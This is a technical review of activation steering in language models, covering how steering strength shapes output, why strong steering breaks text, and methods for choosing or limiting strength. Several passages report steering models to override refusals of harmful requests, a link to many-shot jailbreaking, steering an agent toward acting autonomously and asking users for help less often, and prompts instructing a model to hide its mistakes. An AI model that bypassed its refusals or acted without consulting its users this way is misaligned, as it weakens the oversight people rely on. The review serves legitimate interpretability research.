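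The paper illustrates its setting with a vocabulary of three lower-case letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Suppose the three letters of each alphabet have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% after a context in that alphabet, and 6%, 3.5% and 0.5% after any other context. A researcher builds a vector from lower-case contexts minus capital ones and applies it to a prompt in capitals:

| s | "a" | "b" | "c" | All capitals | All Greek |
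|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 13% | 3% | 42% | 15% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 56% | 15% | 27% | under 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 26% | 3% | 71% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At *s* = 1 the model behaves exactly as it would after a lower-case prompt. Above 1, it produces a distribution that no context in the data would give.

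### Four results

As steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. A token peaks when its M equals the average of M at that strength, for the reason already given for exponential tilting. In the example, "b" peaks at about 1.1 and "a" at about 1.6. The Greek letters peak earlier, at 0.5, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that off-target tokens always peak before target ones. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. In the example, this is "c", the rarest lower-case letter, because its probability differs most in relative terms between the two sets of contexts. The average of M starts at a different value for each prompt, which moves the peaks, so no single strength can be ideal for every prompt.

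The target concept as a whole never loses probability. Write F for the total probability of the target tokens. Its log-odds change at the rate

d/ds log( F / (1 − F) ) = average M of the target tokens − average M of all other tokens

The right-hand side is always positive and cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest M in the vocabulary. F therefore follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near 100%. The curve is not exactly logistic because the rate varies with *s*. In the example, the rate starts at 3.9 and settles at 3.0.

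Other concepts can gain for a while, as the Greek letters do, but any concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M ends at a probability of zero. (The paper's prose describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered value, which contradicts its own limit formula.)

The third result is about cost. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text, and near *s* = 0 steering raises it by

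ΔCE(s) ≈ (s²/2) · Σⱼ πⱼ Varⱼ(M)

where πⱼ is the share of context *j* in the training data and Varⱼ(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that could follow it. There is no term in *s* itself because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the cost, while the log-odds of the target concept only about double their gain. Small doses are cheap.

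Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance, which follows for a perfectly trained model predicting its own training data. But a real model has errors that a little steering might happen to correct, and a developer who wants polite answers may not mind slightly worse predictions of average web text.

The last result applies to real transformers. If R(s) stands for everything the later layers add after the intervention, and LN for the rescaling before the output, then

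logits(s) = LN(h + s·v + R(s)) · Wᵀ

Each later layer rescales its input before using it, so R(s) stays bounded however large *s* is. As *s* grows, s·v becomes much larger than both *h* and R(s), and the final rescaling cancels the factor of *s*. The logits therefore approach LN(v)·Wᵀ, which gives every prompt the same distribution of next words, and cross-entropy levels off instead of growing with s².

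This also limits the exp(s·M) rule. In the simplified model, the gaps between logits keep growing with strength until one token has nearly all the probability, but in a transformer the gaps stop growing, so several tokens can share the probability even at an enormous strength. Those tokens depend only on the vector, and a researcher can find them without generating any text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a related check, multiplying the steering direction by the output matrix to measure how strongly it favours the target token. Across five models, this measure correlated with how steerable each concept was, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.91.

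### Eleven models and twelve concepts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using twelve concepts that included joy, evil, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine.

To test the first prediction, the researchers tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at *s* = 200. Most rose and fell in probability as *s* increased to 200, and a few rose throughout. With steering at middle or late layers, these tokens usually fitted the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy or "Pythagorean" for mathematics. Steering at early layers produced curves with similar shapes, but the tokens were less often relevant. Under the simple theory, the tokens with the highest M should also end up the most likely. That held at the final layer but not in general at intermediate ones, where later layers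 can still change the vector's effect.

For the S-curve, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped. Joy gave cleaner curves than harder concepts such as lying, and steering at early layers gave erratic curves. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. They told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so these curves measure only whether the concept appears.

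In some cases the output did not follow the S-curve. At certain layers, over a range of strengths, the most likely next token was a hyphen or a full stop, so the model produced strings of punctuation and the concept became less common as *s* increased. The simplified model cannot reproduce this failure because it assigns every token to a concept and gives every off-target token a negative or zero M.

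The judge caused another deviation when the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil. The measured curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter prompt, with examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count, removed most of this false rise. The judge's model family had also written the example texts, which could have introduced a shared bias. However, judges from the Qwen and Mistral families gave similar curves. A small Qwen model without instruction training was unreliable as a judge.

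The prediction that steering would hurt general performance was the best supported. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest around *s* = 0 in all the models, rose as steering got stronger in either direction, and levelled off at large strengths. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### Steering as a change in prior odds

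A separate theory reaches a similar curve from a different starting point. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the model as dividing its belief between two hypotheses: that it should answer in a certain persona, or that it should not. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for one hypothesis. Steering changes the prior odds, the odds before any evidence. If the model represents the persona as a direction, each unit of strength adds the same amount to the log-odds:

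log-odds of the persona = a·s + b + γ·Nᵏ

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt, and the constants *a*, *b*, γ and *k* come from fitting the data. The exponent *k* is below 1, so each example has less effect than the one before.

For a choice between two answers, this agrees with the token formula. Multiplying the probability of "Yes" by exp(s·M_yes) and that of "No" by exp(s·M_no) adds s·(M_yes − M_no) to the log-odds, which is a straight line in *s*. The Bayesian account adds a prediction about how steering and prompting combine. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes the more likely hypothesis:

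N* = ( −(a·s + b) / γ )^(1/k)

With invented values of a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the formulas give:

| s | Probability of the persona with no examples | Examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 9 |
| 1 | 12% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 27% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 88% | 0 |

Behaviour can flip suddenly even though the log-odds change at a steady rate. A developer who tests this model at *s* = 1 without examples would see the persona in about one answer in eight, and could miss that four examples would raise it to half of answers. The unsteered model would need sixteen. Bigelow and colleagues connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model copies it.

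The researchers tested the account on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer whether it would say each one. They varied the steering strength from −10 to 10 and the number of examples from 0 to 128. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 at strengths left out of the fitting, and the correlation for the flip points was 0.97. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B were similar, although the flip points were less accurate for Qwen, at 0.91. Most of the omitted strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the formula extrapolates. The formula fits averages over many questions better than it fits individual answers.

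The straight line holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, the range was about −3 to 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even after long prompts full of examples. The transformer limit may explain this. A model whose output no longer depends on the prompt would match the persona exactly half the time, because the persona answers "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half. *Why Steering Works* (2026) extends the formula past the linear range by multiplying the steering term by a factor that decays at high strength.

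### Why the measured curves differ

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest sweep, with 1.42 million steered responses covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano classified each response as under-steered (the concept was missing), successful (the response showed the concept and answered the prompt coherently) or over-steered (the response no longer answered coherently).

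As the strength rose, the share of under-steered responses only fell and the share of over-steered ones only rose. The remaining responses were successes, and their share rose and then fell, peaking where a small increase in strength would over-steer as many responses as it would correct. For some concepts, nearly all responses went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of strengths, while other concepts had a wide range that worked. Results also varied by prompt, but less.

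Averaged over all strengths tested, 11% to 23% of responses were successful, depending on the model and method. These averages include many strengths that were far too low or too high, so careful tuning would do better. Steering toward surface features such as emojis and capital letters succeeded about half as often as steering toward features like asking a clarifying question or adopting a persona.

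Fan and colleagues did not grade how strong the concept was, so their curves don't show whether the trait itself ever declines. Bas and Novak (2025) measured this in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the trait, coherence and relevance separately. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. For most behaviours, the trait score rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell. A minority, mostly involving style and formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

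This seems to contradict the S-curve, in which the target concept never declines. The judges' different criteria probably explain much of the difference. A string of disconnected cheerful words passes a test that checks for any word related to joy, but it would score poorly on a rubric for how a joyful person answers questions. So whether the target score peaks and then falls depends partly on how much coherence the definition of the trait requires.

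Bas and Novak also compared types of behaviour and found that steering worked worst for public figures such as Marie Curie. Their average trait score was 51 under steering and 89 when a prompt told the model whom to imitate. The vector could shift the style but did not supply the biographical knowledge. Other rankings are less certain. Personas such as pirates peaked higher than personality traits in the sweep but scored lower in the comparison with prompting (67 versus 91).

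An average can also hide what happens to individual responses. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that most responses were either on topic or completely derailed, with few in between. A smooth decline in average quality may therefore mean that more responses are failing outright, rather than that all responses are getting slightly worse.

Some curves have other shapes altogether. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a version of Qwen 3.5 that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. The vectors came from trained classifiers, not from a difference of means. Yap describes three patterns over 50 scenarios:

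- For autonomy, the effect rose and then collapsed. At a strength of 2, the model took 2.1 actions of its own per scenario, up from 0.3, and it asked the user for help much less often. Above 5 it stopped using tools altogether.
- For eagerness to use tools, a moderate dose backfired. The share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38% to 58% at a strength of 2. At 3, the model made 4.3 calls per scenario, up from 1.3, and most of them were web searches.
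- For persistence and risk-taking, steering reduced requests for help but put nothing in their place, at any strength.

The second pattern would mislead anyone who stopped increasing the strength once results got worse. But Yap mainly tested strengths of 1, 2 and 3, which is very few points for establishing the shape of a curve. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies a fourth pattern, in which some directions correctly detect a concept but steadily reduce it as they are added with more strength.

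The effect of a given steering strength also depends on the model. *Same recipe, different curves*, a small comparison by the blogger bamdad, applied one method to three models of similar size and measured strength as a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector. When steered toward formality, Qwen2.5-7B was most formal at about 0.05 and became less formal at higher strengths. Llama 3.1 8B kept getting more formal until its text broke down, and its highest usable strength was about 0.2. At 0.28, Qwen's scores on MMLU and school mathematics both fell to zero, while Llama kept around two-thirds of its unsteered scores.

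The formality vector for the third model, Mistral-7B, was noise. When bamdad rebuilt it from different subsets of the examples, it pointed in a different direction each time, sometimes nearly the opposite one. The model's flat formality curve is therefore not evidence that it resists steering. With only one vector per model and concept, the difference between Qwen and Llama could also have causes other than their design.

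Researchers disagree about whether such failures are predictable from the examples. Bas and Novak found no relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.05). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets, using a signal-to-noise ratio:

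‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

Dividing by the variance is one likely reason for the disagreement, since a large difference between two averages can be unreliable if the examples vary widely. The studies also measured different outcomes. Bas and Novak scored generated text, including text that strong steering had damaged, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how steeply the logits of multiple-choice answers changed with *s*. A good signal-to-noise ratio may therefore predict a steep initial slope without predicting where the peak lies. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that a straight line does not fit its dose–response data, so a slope depends on the doses used to measure it.

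### Choosing one strength

A developer who wants a single strength first needs a sensible unit. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) cites working ranges of 3 to 4 for Mistral-7B and 20 to 23 for Falcon-7B. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests strengths up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are smaller at the chosen layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) removes this difference by scaling the push to the activation it changes:

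h + s·‖h‖·v̂

where v̂ is the vector rescaled to length 1. A strength of 0.1 then means a push one-tenth as long as the current activation, at any layer of any model.

Pushes of equal size still affect Qwen and Llama differently, and a model can withstand larger pushes in some directions than in others. Yap's tool-use vector left the model coherent in 74% of scenarios at 12.8 times the residual stream's root-mean-square size, while another vector caused collapse at 10.2 times. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) therefore measures the range over which each vector works and rescales that range to run from −1 to 1.

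Steering strength can also be measured in units of the raw difference of means, where *s* = 1 adds the whole gap between the two averages. *Genesis Steering* (2026) measured the strength needed to flip a model's response between refusal and compliance on a set of harmful requests. The median was between 0.8 and 2.5 times the gap, depending on the vector, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B. Most of the variation reflected the vectors' lengths. So *s* = 1 is a reasonable place to start a search, but it would often leave the behaviour unchanged.

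With a unit chosen, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a search in two steps:

1. Find the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates, meaning that a few tokens take most of the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt.
2. Below that strength, choose the one that gives the most of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set budget.

Their theory narrows the search but does not supply the budget, which depends on how much quality the developer is willing to lose.

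*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) follows a similar rule with a judge's scores. It tries whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers and keeps the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75. It then searches around that strength in steps of 0.1. Each setting gets only five test questions, so differences between neighbouring strengths may be mostly noise. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) instead uses the largest strength, up to 2, at which performance is still rising. This rule needs no coherence threshold, but it would stop too early if performance dipped before rising.

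Another approach limits how far the output distribution may move. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses the largest strength that keeps the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered next-token distributions below a threshold ε. In the simplified model, that divergence is about s²·Var(M)/2 for small *s*, so the rule allows

s ≈ √( 2ε / Var(M) )

Quadrupling the threshold doubles the permitted strength. The rule lowers the strength where the vector would change the likely tokens a lot, but it doesn't measure whether the trait has appeared.

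Choosing a fixed steering strength by trying a grid of values works better than training it to make example answers more probable. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the grid search gave an average accuracy of 65% over eleven tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 49% for a strength trained on next-token prediction. The other three models showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that a task has many acceptable answers, while the training objective rewards only the wording of the examples. A strength that varied with the context did considerably better than the best fixed strength, reaching 87%.

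Searching for the right steering strength takes a lot of computation because each candidate strength requires generating and judging full responses. Fan and colleagues reduce this with a classifier that compares the model's activations with and without steering, up to the sixth generated token, and predicts whether the full response will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. On concepts absent from its training, the classifier scored about 0.7 out of 1 on macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally. Guiding the search with this classifier gave a strength close to the best available, with a small fraction of the usual computation.

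Whichever rule a developer uses to choose the strength, they need to test it on questions not used to choose it, or the reported peak will be too high. *Playing Devil's Advocate* splits its questions in half, chooses each strength on one half and reports results mainly on the other.

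## Why strong steering breaks the text

The same steering strength can appear more or less damaging depending on the measure, because few measures detect every fault. A steered reply can be fluent but irrelevant, for example, or it can stay on topic but never end.

### Measuring coherence

Another language model can grade the text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that rates each reply's coherence from 0 to 100, based on fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. The trait being steered is rated with a separate prompt, so a kind but garbled reply can score well for kindness and badly for coherence.

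Another measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, which researchers use for two different tests. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) computes the perplexity of summaries written by steered models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) checks how well the steered model predicts ordinary Wikipedia passages. A summary that repeats one phrase in a loop can score well on the first test, because the repetition is easy to predict once it has started.

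A judge's score can fail to reflect a large drop in accuracy on questions with known answers. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B towards unrelated concepts while it solved school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 11%, but its overall score on the *AxBench* scale was 0.66 out of 2, not far below the 0.74 that the same method earned on everyday instructions. A reply can mention the concept, stay on the subject and read well even when its final answer is wrong.

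The steering strength that looks best depends on the measure. When Braun and colleagues steered the sentiment of summaries by Llama 8B, overlap with the reference summaries stayed level up to a strength of 1.5. The variety of word pairs was more sensitive at moderate strengths, so a developer who tracked only overlap would allow stronger steering. Herbster and colleagues compared their judge with the cross-entropy of steered replies under the unsteered model. For compassion, cross-entropy was lowest near the strength they had chosen with the judge. For honesty under uniform steering, it rose at the higher strengths, which suggested using a lower one. They measured cross-entropy over only the first 50 tokens, so this check would miss a loop that starts later.

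### How the text fails

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) divides the failures of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into repetition collapse, in which the text loops, and truncation collapse, in which it stops too soon. The researchers steered seven behaviours relevant to alignment and found that collapse sets in abruptly. The risk depended on the behaviour and on whether they were increasing or decreasing it. A steering strength that is safe for making a model more cautious may therefore break the text when used to make it less cautious.

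Truncation is easy to overlook because a one-word answer contains no repeated phrases or grammatical errors. A developer has to check length as well.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of repetition from steering Gemma 2 2B to answer a request it would normally refuse. Under one method, the reply opened with "Here are some common" and then broke down into fragments, mostly the word "here". The safe range of strengths can also be narrow. At a fixed strength of 1, steering Llama 3.2 1B away from refusing corrected 73% of the replies that needed it. At 1.5 it corrected 5%, although perplexity rose only from 5.8 to 7.6. For Gemma 2 9B, the same increase in strength raised the share corrected from 86% to 94%.

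Answer length is one reason for sudden collapse. If steering adds a 0.1% chance of derailing at each token, 26% of 300-token answers derail, and at 1% per token, 95% do. The model then continues from the derailed text, which makes recovery harder. Tests that score only one token can't detect either effect. The method that produced the "here" loop corrected all of Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about refusal, but only 1% of its open-ended replies.

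Braun and colleagues found that summaries got worse in two stages as steering grew stronger. Models first wrote coherent text but invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Steering for sentiment caused more invention than steering for readability, presumably because a cheerful summary needs cheerful events, while a simple one needs only simpler words. Quality generally fell substantially beyond a strength of 2, but it fell beyond 1 when Llama 8B was steered for toxicity. Models steered for toxicity often produced loops of toxic words instead of toxic summaries. Larger models withstood stronger steering.

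Strong steering also worsened the target score. For topic, the score rose as strength increased to 2 but was lower at 5, where the text had broken down. For readability, Llama 1B's text was simplest at a strength of 1, scoring 4.9 (lower is simpler), compared with 6.0 without steering and 5.4 at a strength of 2.

Steering can also make a model lose the user's topic while its sentences stay fluent, so a test of grammar alone would miss the failure. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) steered a model away from the subject of bananas and then asked it to continue a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. The model instead wrote about creating "an instance of the 'User' class", a programming task.

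Some replies stay on topic but never finish. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards compassion with a uniform push, the average reply grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. They had capped replies at 1,024 tokens, so most were probably cut off before they ended. Qwen3.6 27B did not have this problem.

A milder fault is repetition in answers that are otherwise correct. In five-turn conversations about a concealed mistake, the steered Llama stayed close to the honest baseline in honesty and coherence, but it repeated more of its earlier sentences under the uniform push than under gentler methods. In ten-turn conversations about distress, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn.

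### Angle and length

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes the activation's direction and length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to the steering vector. In the plane containing both, the activation's coordinates are (0, 10), where the first number measures the concept and the second represents everything else the activation encodes.

| Push | New activation | Length | Angle turned | "Everything else", rescaled to length 10 |
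|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | 10 | 0° | 10 |
| 5 | (5, 10) | 11.2 | 27° | 8.9 |
| 10 | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 45° | 7.1 |
| 20 | (20, 10) | 22.4 | 63° | 4.5 |
| 50 | (50, 10) | 51.0 | 79° | 2.0 |

The push leaves the second coordinate at 10, but later layers rescale their input, so they receive less of the original content as the push gets stronger (last column). This could plausibly explain why the output loses the user's topic. In the limit of very large strengths, it makes every prompt give the same output.

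The same steering strength can also overshoot on one token and fall short on another, because their activations start in different places. An activation at (6, 8) already points partly in the steering direction. A push of 10 moves it to (16, 8), which makes it 79% longer and leaves it only 27° from that direction. The same push moves an activation at (−6, 8) to (4, 8), which makes it 11% shorter and leaves it 63° from the steering direction.

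Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of an activation's direction and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They first trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the whole activation, its direction alone or its length alone. Direction alone worked almost as well as the whole activation, while length alone was barely better than guessing. So for these concepts, steering should change the trait mainly by turning the activation.

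The extra length that steering adds to an activation does not seem to be what damages the text. Aparin and Gaintseva compared spherical steering, which turns the activation but keeps its length fixed, with adding just enough of the vector to turn each token to the same angle, which lets the length grow. At large angles, spherical steering raised perplexity much more and lost more accuracy on MMLU.

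They then fixed the angle at about 46° from the steering direction (a cosine of 0.7) and varied only the length. Making the activation 20% longer than the original cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while trait scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all lengths. The longest setting had the lowest perplexity in every run, so an even longer activation might have done better.

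They hypothesize that a longer vector can hold more, so at a fixed length a strong concept leaves less room for the rest of the context. The two-dimensional example is consistent with this. Turning (0, 10) to a cosine of 0.7 gives (7, 7.1) at the original length, (8.4, 8.6) with 20% extra, and (9.8, 10) by plain addition. All three point the same way, so they are identical once the next layer rescales them. But that layer adds its update to the vector as it was before rescaling, and this overwrites more of the original content when that content has shrunk from 10 to 7.1.

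Length explains only part of the damage. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same push to every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. Two methods that preserved length did different amounts of damage because they distributed the turning differently across tokens. The experiments used one layer per model and did not establish a rule for choosing the length. A better length reduces the damage from a large turn, which moves the peak, but turning towards the concept still leaves a smaller share of the activation for everything else.

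### Uniform and target-limited pushes

Herbster and colleagues tested whether it helps to push only the tokens that need it. They gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts telling it to hide its mistakes or to dismiss users in distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. For each trait they trained a classifier on 50 scenarios. The classifier supplies a direction and a boundary *m* between good and bad activations. If ρ is a token's position along that direction, the three methods are:

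- **Uniform:** add α times the average gap between good and bad activations to every token.
- **Target:** if ρ is below *m*, move the token to a fixed target, α standard deviations above the average good response. Otherwise leave it alone.
- **Mirror:** if ρ is below *m*, add 2α(m − ρ). At α = 1 this reflects the token to the same distance on the good side.

They tested these strengths across all 80 layers and chose the setting that produced the most of the trait while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. Under the bad prompts without steering, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty and 25 for compassion. Under good prompts, it scored 93 and 81, with coherence of about 95. Its ordinary MMLU accuracy was 82%.

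| Trait and method | Best α (range tried) | Trait | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, uniform | 4 (1 to 5) | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Honesty, target | 36 (0 to 36) | 77 | 87 | 66% |
| Honesty, mirror | 4 (1 to 4) | 62 | 89 | 79% |
| Compassion, uniform | 2 (1 to 5) | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Compassion, target | 24 (0 to 36) | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Compassion, mirror | 3 (1 to 4) | 71 | 95 | 82% |

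For honesty, the judge's coherence scores are almost the same for all three methods, but MMLU accuracy differs by 13 points. The target method did worst on MMLU even though it was designed to leave good tokens alone. On Llama, many tokens from ordinary questions fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the method treats them as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target. That target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest response. This is a smaller distance than it sounds, because the standard deviation is for averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do. The mirror method gives tokens just below the boundary only a small push, which probably explains why it lowered MMLU accuracy less.

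The uniform push failed at higher strengths. Under compassion steering, MMLU fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing, and coherence dropped severely in layers beyond the thirtieth. The mirror method kept its benchmark scores at every strength tried, so it has a much wider safe range, though this is partly because its effect is weaker. On Qwen, it raised honesty only to 54, compared with 80 for the uniform push at the same coherence, but it did better on compassion, with 78 against 71.

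The experiments don't show whether stopping at a target removes the peak. For honesty, both limited methods worked best at the largest strengths tested, on both models, so the sweeps ended too early to show any decline after a peak.

Braun and colleagues tried a simpler limit: they stopped steering any token that had already passed the average positive example. With Gemma 4B at a strength of 1, this reduced the damage to summaries but also weakened control. Adding a prompt that asked for the same trait worked better. With Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 plus a prompt shifted sentiment about as much as a strength of 1.5 alone. The prompt replaces some of the steering, so the developer can stay further below the peak, although the text still broke down at large strengths.

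### Staying within the normal range

Vogels and colleagues choose the strength separately for each token and layer. They collect activations from prompts on which the model shows the wanted behaviour and measure how far a new activation lies from that group. Their measure, the Mahalanobis distance, counts a step as large if the group varies little in that direction. The strength is

the largest s for which d(h + s·v) ≤ ε

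where d is the distance and ε is the distance that contains 95% of the group. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *s*, so the program can solve for the strength directly. If no strength brings the activation inside the limit, it uses the one that comes closest.

In one dimension, suppose the wanted activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so that 95% lie between about 6 and 14. A token at 3 gets a push of 11, one at 12 gets a push of 2, and one at 16 gets a push of −2. All three end up at 14, the upper edge of the normal range.

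The researchers compared this with two fixed strengths and with MERA, an earlier method that pushes each token up to a calibrated threshold. The figures below are averages over six models and three open-ended tasks. Success is the share of unwanted replies that steering corrects, and it counts as negative when steering spoils good replies instead.

| Method | Success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.55 | 4.7 |
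| Fixed strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

Much of the advantage came from choosing a suitable strength for each task. On refusal, where a fixed strength of 1 was already about right, the two methods had nearly equal success (0.86 and 0.84), and the fixed strength gave lower perplexity. The gains came on the other two tasks, where 1 was often too weak. Tuning the fixed strength for each task might have closed some of the gap.

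MERA also stops at a target, yet it produced the "here" loop and most of the high perplexities. A poor target may be part of the reason, because Vogels and colleagues calibrated MERA's threshold on a spam-detection dataset. They attribute the collapse to larger average pushes, and on refusal MERA averaged 0.28 against 0.12 for their own method. But their method averaged 0.33 on another task without collapsing, so the average push predicts little unless we also know how large a push the behaviour can take before the text breaks.

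The cap keeps the steering strength below the point where more steering makes results worse, but that point still exists. The cap also adds a setting to choose, ε, which controls how tight the limit is. In the researchers' tests on Gemma 2 2B, a looser limit gave slightly better control. The cap covers only part of the activation, because the researchers first compress it to the directions that carry about 40% of the variation. A token can look normal in those directions and still be unusual in the others.

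### Scaling the push by context

Much of the damage from steering falls on text that needed no steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add a gate to each layer, a classifier that estimates how likely it is that a token belongs to the unwanted kind of text. If the gate's output is *g*, between 0 and 1, and T(h; λ) is the activation after ordinary steering at a global strength λ, the new activation is

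(1 − g)·h + g·T(h; λ)

They trained the gates for toxicity on just 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, then varied λ from 0 to 10. To compare methods at equal cost, they took the setting with the least toxicity that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3%. For difference-of-means steering the results were:

| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Steered, no gate | Steered, with gate |
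|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

Both limits on damage use ordinary text, where the gate should stay nearly closed. They therefore measure how well the gate protects other tasks, but not the damage to replies it steers. In the banana example, the gated model continued the fairy tale sensibly even at twice the strength that had turned the tale into programming talk. But when a prompt about a monkey eating bananas opened the gate, the model wrote that the monkey "lives in the file".

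The gate moves the peak to a higher λ. With a simple additive vector, a token receives a push of g·λ·v, so at λ = 10 a neutral token with a gate value of 0.05 gets 0.5v, half of a normal push. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues still saw sharp drops in MMLU and fluency at high strengths.

They also trained the gate and the steering function together, with a penalty for changing the activations of neutral sentences. On Gemma, this reduced toxicity to between 0.9% and 1.6%, compared with 2.3% when they trained the gate separately for the same steering method. On the two Qwen models, training them together did no better than training the gate separately.

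### Training the strength with the direction

Bao and colleagues learn the strength instead of searching for it. They train both *s* and *v* so that the model gives example responses containing the concept. The two need different learning rates. For a model whose activations have *n* numbers, their analysis suggests a rate proportional to √n for *s* and to 1/√n for *v*, which keeps the combined push from growing out of control or barely changing.

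On 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, this method scored 0.74 out of 2 overall. Training the vector at randomly sampled strengths and then searching for the best one scored 0.66, while training it at a fixed strength of 1 before the search scored only 0.07. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, by contrast, a grid search beat a trained strength. The results probably differ because Bao and colleagues let the direction adapt along with the strength.

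Tuning is still necessary because results depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting size of *s*. The best concept scores came from moderately large values of both. But a developer has to find these settings only once for each layer of a model, rather than for every concept.

Learning the strength did not prevent the damage either. The drop in mathematics accuracy from 79% to 11% occurred with a jointly trained vector. Its training rewarded including the concept, and the training examples included nothing to protect arithmetic. When the researchers cut the learned strength to 80% or 50% afterwards, they still had to trade benchmark accuracy against having the model include the concept when prompted to avoid it.

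Steering fewer tokens helped more. Bao and colleagues trained vectors that act only on the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The model still looks back at those tokens while it writes, but nothing disturbs the activations of each new word directly. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics problems:

| Model | Unsteered | Every token steered | Four prompt tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
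| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 11% | 51% |
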